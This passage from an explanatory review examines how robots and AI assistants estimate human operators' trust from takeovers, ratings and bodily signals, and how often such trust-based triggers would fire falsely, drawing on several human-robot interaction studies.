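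The robot chooses its action by model predictive control. Before each object, it calculates the best sequence of actions for the next five objects and takes only the first action. As before, it always tries easy objects alone. With hard objects, it asks for help whenever engagement is below 5, regardless of trust. At higher engagement, it asks only if trust is below a threshold, which falls as the supervisor becomes more absorbed in her own task.

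The 80 per cent rule also explains most of this. With engagement at 5, an attempt would be worth more than a request only if trust were above 10, the top of the scale, whereas with engagement at 8, trust of about 4.4 is enough.

The robot can ask the operator for help even when she is already doing badly at her own task. It stops and waits after a request, so she can finish with the ball before she picks up the joystick. If the robot made an attempt instead and she was worried about it, she would have to watch it at once. The trust model therefore reduces her workload by giving her a job that can wait, whereas a workload trigger might have given the robot more to do.

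In the test, the robot no longer had access to trust ratings. It estimated the supervisor's trust and engagement with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses and favours those that best fit her tracking and interruptions. The median score was 65.75, against 57 for a robot that never asked, and there were 16 interruptions instead of 23. Only five people took part, so the test is best read as showing that the method can run without ratings.

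### Changing the information instead of the control

A system can also respond to trust without changing who does what. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) estimated trust and workload together and used the estimates to choose how much information to show.

Participants searched buildings that might contain gunmen. Before each search, a robot recommended light or heavy armour, and the participant made the final choice. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but participants wearing light armour lost another 20 seconds if they met gunmen. The robot was right 70 per cent of the time. It could show its recommendation alone, with a reading of the danger level, or with both that reading and seven thermal images from inside the building.

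The model treats trust and workload as two hidden states, each high or low. It infers trust from whether the person follows the recommendation, and workload from how quickly she decides. A decision in less than about 1.2 seconds suggests low workload. Akash and colleagues fitted the model to 196 people recruited online. When trust was high, people followed the recommendation 98 per cent of the time, and when it was low, they rejected it more than 99 per cent of the time. The model's trust state is therefore almost the same as compliance, but the grocery supervisors often let the robot continue even when their trust was low.

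The design shows why more trust isn't always better. Gunmen were in half of the buildings. Someone who follows every recommendation of light armour takes 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23, or 9 seconds on average, while someone who ignores the robot and puts on heavy armour takes only 7. The images could help people recognise mistaken recommendations, but they take time to study. In most situations, showing the images was most likely to turn high trust into low trust. Akash and colleagues regard this as a benefit when the recommendation is wrong.

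Their controller decides how much information to show based on the estimated trust and workload, the current recommendation, and whether the last one was correct. It balances good decisions against quick ones. They tested three versions against an aid that did not adapt, and concluded that varying the information can optimise the team's performance.

This approach avoids some of the conflict between workload and trust triggers, because the estimates change only what the screen shows and the human always decides. It also has a narrower use, since better information about the robot won't take a task away from an overloaded operator.

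### One model of trust for everyone?

Akash and colleagues assumed that one model could represent the general population, and Mangalindan and colleagues fitted a single set of probabilities to all their participants. Xu fitted a separate model to each person, as did Li and Zhang, but this requires data from that person first. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025), Williams, Chapman and colleagues tried a compromise, sorting people into a few groups with similar patterns of trust.

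In one simulation, 51 people supervised a ring of robots searching a large area for 30 survivors. They could widen the ring to search faster or narrow it to detect survivors more reliably. While supervising, they also solved subtraction problems and reported rises and falls in their trust. The simulation paused if 45 seconds passed without a report. Such interruptions would make ratings an awkward trigger in real work.

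Williams and colleagues modelled trust with an equation similar to Mangalindan and Srivastava's:

trust next = A × trust now + B × performance + constant

Performance is the recent rate of finding survivors minus the average rate so far. The equation uses one set of values when performance is worse than average and another when it is better. Using two sets lets it represent people who lose trust quickly and regain it slowly.

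They grouped participants by their values of A and found three patterns. They called 59.2 per cent ambivalent because their trust rose and fell at about the same speed. Another 32.6 per cent were pessimistic, meaning they lost trust quickly and gained it slowly, and 8.2 per cent were optimistic, with the opposite pattern. These percentages correspond to 29, 16 and 4 people out of 49, so two participants seem to be missing from the count.

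The difference in speed is large. The closer A is to 1, the more slowly trust moves towards its new level. For the pessimistic group, A is 0.988 when performance is poor and 0.997 when it is good, so trust covers half the distance to its new level in about 57 updates when performance is poor and about 231 when it is good. The optimistic group needs about 173 updates when performance is poor and 24 when it is good, and the ambivalent group needs about 346 and 231. A robot that used the ambivalent pattern for a pessimist would therefore correctly predict how fast her trust changes when the search went well, but would predict far too slow a change when it went badly.

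The labels may be too simple, though. In the pessimistic group, B is negative, so finding more survivors lowers predicted trust. Perhaps these people were responding to something other than the search results, such as how long the search was taking. The label describes how fast predicted trust changes in the fitted equation, which may not reflect a pessimistic attitude.

To test the groups, Williams and colleagues fitted the models to each person's first full session and used them to predict trust during the second. In the worst cases, the group models made smaller errors than the single model for everyone. The pessimistic and optimistic models also did better by this measure than models fitted to individuals, which had probably fitted chance features of the first session. Grouping looks promising if a system can identify a new operator's group early on.

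The robots in this study did not respond to the estimates. Williams and colleagues plan to add a program that estimates the supervisor's trust during the search and adjusts the robots' behavior to guide her trust towards an appropriate level.

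## What would a false trigger look like when the signal is trust?

A system that acts on inferred trust will sometimes infer it wrongly. Suppose the operator of a search robot trusts it to drive, but takes the joypad for a minute to look behind a fallen door. If the robot treats this as distrust and lowers its level of autonomy, she has to steer across open ground while she answers the radio. This is a false trigger because her trust in the robot has not changed. A missed trigger would occur if she lost confidence in the robot but was too busy to take over, so the robot kept its level of autonomy.

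### Why people take over

An operator may take over from a robot out of distrust, but also because the task is hard, out of boredom, or to test the robot. Some of the people who took control back from Chiou and colleagues' switcher only wanted to read a hazard sign. During practice for the grocery-shelf experiment, Mangalindan and colleagues asked supervisors to interrupt the robot now and then to learn how the joystick worked. Their model treats an interruption like a failure, so if it had been running during practice, its estimate of trust would have fallen with each of these requested interruptions.

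An example with invented numbers shows how much task difficulty matters. Suppose 20 of every 100 operators distrust the robot and take control from it 40 per cent of the time, whether the task is easy or hard. Operators who trust the robot take control 10 per cent of the time on easy tasks and 30 per cent of the time on hard ones.

| Per 100 operators | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers by the 20 who distrust the robot | 8 | 8 |
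| Takeovers by the 80 who trust it | 8 | 24 |
| Chance that a takeover reflects distrust | 50% | 25% |

A robot that gave up autonomy after every takeover would be wrong half the time on easy tasks and three quarters of the time on hard ones. It would also miss the 12 of 20 distrustful operators who did not take over. As with workload classifiers, many triggers are false partly because the state they are meant to detect is uncommon.

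Waiting for a second takeover helps much more on easy tasks. If an operator's takeovers are independent, the probability of distrust after two in a row is 80 per cent on easy tasks but only 31 per cent on hard ones. A robot that used the easy-task rates everywhere would greatly overestimate the probability of distrust on hard tasks.

The rates that Mangalindan and colleagues estimated are more favourable. In their model, supervisors interrupt 6 per cent of attempts at hard objects when trust is high and 57 per cent when it is low. If 20 per cent of supervisors have low trust, an interruption has a 70 per cent chance of coming from one of them. However, the algorithm defined the two trust states to explain the interruptions as well as possible, so part of the link between interruptions and low trust comes from how the states were defined.

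Trust ratings provide a more independent check. In the later experiment by Mangalindan and Srivastava, supervisors' ratings averaged 7.4 out of 10 after a success and 6.2 after an interruption. Interruptions were therefore associated with lower trust, but the average rating after one was still above the middle of the scale. It was 5.0 after interruptions with easy objects and 6.3 after those with hard ones, which fits the pattern in the example. The figure for easy objects is uncertain because, judging from the averages, only about one interruption in eleven involved them.

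How busy people are also affects how often they take over. Supervisors interrupted at a rate of 9.5 per cent when they also had to track a moving ball, compared with 17.3 per cent in an earlier experiment without the ball. Mangalindan and Srivastava suggest that the second task divided their attention. The two experiments used different people, so other differences may have contributed. But a robot that judged trust by interruptions alone could mistake a supervisor with time to watch it for one who distrusts it.

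### Movements and bodily signals

Movements can be just as ambiguous. Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, studied people mixing chemicals with a robot arm's help. Their software recorded where participants were facing, how far their heads moved, how quickly they responded, and how closely their hand speed matched the arm's. The paper cites some research in which people uneasy about a robot move more, and other research in which they freeze until it has finished. Someone standing still could therefore be relaxed or worried.

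Campagna and colleagues used machine learning to work out what each movement meant, and their best classifier was right 84 per cent of the time, but it predicted only which of two robot movements a person would say she trusted more. The arm repeatedly tried a new combination of speed, height and distance from the person, who then said whether she trusted it more than the best one so far. As the researchers acknowledge, these choices do not measure absolute trust, because a person who trusts both movements, or neither, still has to pick one. The classifier could help a robot move in a more reassuring way, but a trigger for changing control needs a measure of whether the person trusts the robot enough to let it act alone.

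*PPTP* (2025) reports a classifier for construction work that combines heart, skin and muscle signals with a measure of how well the person and robot are working together. It identified trust with over 80 per cent accuracy on a three-level scale and 74.3 per cent on a seven-level scale. If the levels were equally common, guessing would be right 33 and 14 per cent of the time, so the inputs do carry information about the trust labels.

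It is less clear that the information is specific to trust. Earlier programmes used heart signals to detect workload, so an operator under strain might look like one who distrusts the robot. The performance measure could help separate the two, but it could also tie the estimate too closely to performance. An operator who still trusts a robot after a run of bad luck might then appear to have lost confidence in it.

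### When the trigger removes its own evidence

A trust trigger that lowers the robot's autonomy can also remove the evidence needed to correct a mistake. When the grocery robot asks for help, the supervisor picks up the joystick whether or not she trusts it, so her response provides no evidence about her trust. Easy objects provide very little, because supervisors let the robot continue 100 per cent of the time when trust is high and 97 per cent when it is low.

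Suppose a robot estimates a 60 per cent probability that its supervisor's trust is high, and updates it by Bayes' rule using Mangalindan and colleagues' rates. If she lets the robot continue with an easy object, the probability rises only to 61 per cent. With a hard object, it rises to 77 per cent if she lets the robot continue and falls to 14 per cent if she interrupts. Almost all the useful evidence therefore comes from attempts at hard objects, but Mangalindan and colleagues' robot stops making them when the probability falls to 73 per cent or below.

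The robot eventually tries again because its model assumes that asking for help can restore trust. If a failure has lowered the probability to 0.57, repeated requests raise it back above the threshold on that assumption alone, without any confirmation from the supervisor. If requests have no real effect, which is also consistent with the data, the robot will return to hard objects while her trust is as low as before.

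Setting the effect to zero in the model would create a different problem. Successes with easy objects would not raise the probability, so it would stay at 0.57 or fall further. The robot would ask for help with every hard object from then on, even if the supervisor had come to trust it again.

The first grocery experiment avoided this problem because the robot asked for help with hard objects at random, about a third of the time, and attempted the rest. A working robot could likewise occasionally try a hard object when its rule is to ask. Under the experiment's scoring, it would lose little by doing so, since at a probability of 0.57 an attempt is worth 0.90 points on average, compared with 1 point for a request. The loss would be much greater if a failed attempt could injure someone.

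Bodily signals could still be measured after the robot lost its autonomy, but the person would then be doing the job herself, so her signals would probably be poor evidence of how she would feel if the robot did it.

### How well do estimates agree with ratings?

To find out how often trust estimates are wrong, researchers usually compare them with people's own ratings. Mangalindan and colleagues asked supervisors to rate their trust from 0 to 10 each time the robot finished a shelf. They did not use these ratings to build the model. For each rating, they took the median of the model's estimates and fitted a curve:

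probability of high trust = 0.885 / (1 + exp(−1.184 × (rating − 2.932)))

The curve gives a probability of 0.46 at a rating of 3, 0.69 at 4, 0.81 at 5 and 0.88 at 10. The researchers conclude that the model's hidden state is "isomorphic" to reported trust, that is, the two have the same structure. The medians do rise with the ratings, but they don't show how much individual estimates varied, which was more at middling ratings than at high ones.

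On the curve, the robot's threshold of 0.73 corresponds to a rating of about 4.2. Nobody gave a rating below 3, so the robot changes its behaviour near the bottom of the range that people used. The model's estimates of how people behave when trust is low were also among its least certain, so the model may be least dependable near this threshold.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tested five methods of estimating people's trust in an AI assistant that gives advice. For each of 30 questions, participants saw the assistant's answer before making a final decision, then rated their trust in the assistant after learning the correct answer. The methods estimated these ratings from earlier results, such as how often the assistant had been right in the last five questions. On 900 interactions set aside for testing, the correlation between estimated and reported trust ranged from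 0.25 to 0.51.

A trigger depends more on whether a method can identify the moments when trust is very low or very high. Srinivasan and Thomason measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of triggers that are correct with the share of real cases that the method detects. No method scored above 0.50. At a score of 0.50, if the two shares are equal, half the triggers are false and the method misses half the real cases.

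A method with a higher correlation was not always a better trigger. The method with the weakest correlation, which compared the assistant's accuracy with the person's, had the best score for detecting low trust. The method with the strongest correlation scored only 0.39 for detecting high trust. All five methods used simple records of the interaction, so richer signals, such as hesitation before accepting advice, might work better.

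A model that fits someone in one session may also fail in the next. Williams and colleagues attribute the largest errors of their personal models partly to people responding differently in the second session of the survivor search, which followed a rest of only 30 seconds. An operator who returns to a robot after a week might have changed much more.

The ratings are also imperfect. In that study, the software counted every reported rise or fall in trust as a change of 5 percentage points, so a slight doubt would look the same as a serious loss of confidence unless the person reported the serious loss several times.

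Reports are usually sparse as well, because frequent questions disrupt the work. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), people supervising a robot arm that put away coloured cubes could adjust a slider at any time to show how much they trusted the system. The slider can capture changes between questionnaires without stopping the task, but when it doesn't move, the person's trust may be steady or she may have forgotten to adjust it.

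Asking people about their trust might also change how they behave. Srinivasan and Thomason checked this by comparing people who rated their trust with people who did not. When the assistant disagreed with them, those who gave ratings switched to its answer 48.6 per cent of the time, and the others 49.9 per cent. The two groups' final accuracy was also similar, at 61.9 and 60.2 per cent. The ratings seem to have had little effect on reliance in this task. Their effect on trust itself is harder to test because the second group gave no ratings to compare.

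### Separating good timing from more help

Even if its estimates of trust are accurate, a trust trigger might appear to work only because it changes how much help people receive. NASA's researchers used yoked controls in their EEG experiments to separate the effect of timing from that of frequency. Li and Zhang, Mangalindan and colleagues, and Mangalindan and Srivastava compared their trust-aware robots with robots that followed a fixed policy, so their results cannot separate the two effects. A limited search of preprints found no study of trust triggers with a yoked or random control schedule, although one may exist elsewhere.

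Srinivasan and Thomason came closer by adding a group that received help all the time. Their participants were members of the public answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Trust affected how the doctors used advice. They accepted 26 per cent of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 per cent at other times.

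The assistant therefore explained its answer whenever a person's trust rating fell below 5. At these moments, people wrongly rejected its advice 13 to 31 per cent less often than people who received no explanations. Explaining every answer did not bring similar benefits, and it made the doctors' decisions less accurate. In another experiment, the assistant gave reasons to doubt its own answer when trust was above 8. This led people to wrongly accept its advice 10 to 23 per cent less often.

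These results show that more explanation is not always better, but the value of timing remains uncertain because the adaptive group also saw fewer explanations than the group that always got them. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that constant explanations did harm by exposing people to many misleading ones. Showing as few explanations as the adaptive group saw, but at random moments, might also avoid much of that harm.

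The trigger also had an unusual advantage because it used the person's own trust rating. A system that had to infer trust with an F1 score of 0.50 or less would give many of its explanations at the wrong moments and would probably produce a smaller benefit.

A yoked version of the grocery experiment would pair supervisors. The robot would adapt to the first supervisor, then repeat that schedule with the second, asking for help with the same objects. Both would need to see the same successes and failures, since these affect trust. If the robot's estimate of the first supervisor's trust is useful, the first supervisor's team should score higher than the second's.

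However, yoking is harder to interpret with trust than with EEG. Mangalindan and colleagues' robot calculates trust from task events, and the only events the supervisor chooses are interruptions. If neither supervisor in a pair interrupts, the robot would calculate the same trust for both, so the first supervisor's schedule would suit the second equally well. Equal scores could mean either that timing does not matter or that the robot can time its requests well without monitoring anyone, perhaps by asking for help with the next few hard objects after each failure.

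Adding a third group that received the same number of requests at random points would settle this. If the adaptive and yoked groups both did better than the random group, timing would matter. Monitoring the individual would be worthwhile only if the adaptive group also did better than the yoked group.

Such an experiment would have to be much larger than Mangalindan and colleagues' comparison, which included 18 people. If requests do not change trust, a robot that asked at random would average about the same score as one that never asked, and better timing could add at most about 5 points. Luck alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 13 points, so the researchers would need roughly a hundred people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Giving everyone the same sequence of successes and failures would reduce that number.

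### Telling operators that a machine estimates their trust

Srinivasan and Thomason advise designers to tell people when an assistant is modelling their trust, partly because a system could use such a model to manipulate them. They do not report how people react to being told. Knowing this might change the behaviour the system relies on. An operator who knew that each takeover made the robot less autonomous might delay a necessary one to avoid getting the whole job back, and risk a collision. Another operator might take over deliberately to keep more of the work, in effect using the trust trigger as a manual switch.

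In *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams*, Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues (2024) consider the reverse case, in which the machine estimates how far it can trust a person to do a task. They warn that telling people about a low estimate could damage their relationship with the machine. They also argue that people who disagree with the estimate should be able to step in.

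Their paper describes a plan to test this in a simulated search and rescue mission but reports no results. A robot would estimate which tasks each participant was willing to do and divide the work accordingly. Some participants would see a summary of the division before the first mission. Everyone would see one before the second mission and could correct the robot's estimate of their preferences. The researchers would then compare team performance, trust and satisfaction. In a similar experiment, researchers could tell some operators that a robot was acting on an estimate of their trust, leave others uninformed, and compare how often and how late each group took over.

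The Army helicopter pilots valued being able to correct the system's estimate of what they were doing. Correcting an estimate of trust should be easier in one respect, because the operator knows her own attitude better than the robot can estimate it. But a robot that accepts her correction could also ask her directly during a quiet moment and act on the answer, much as Srinivasan and Thomason's assistant did.
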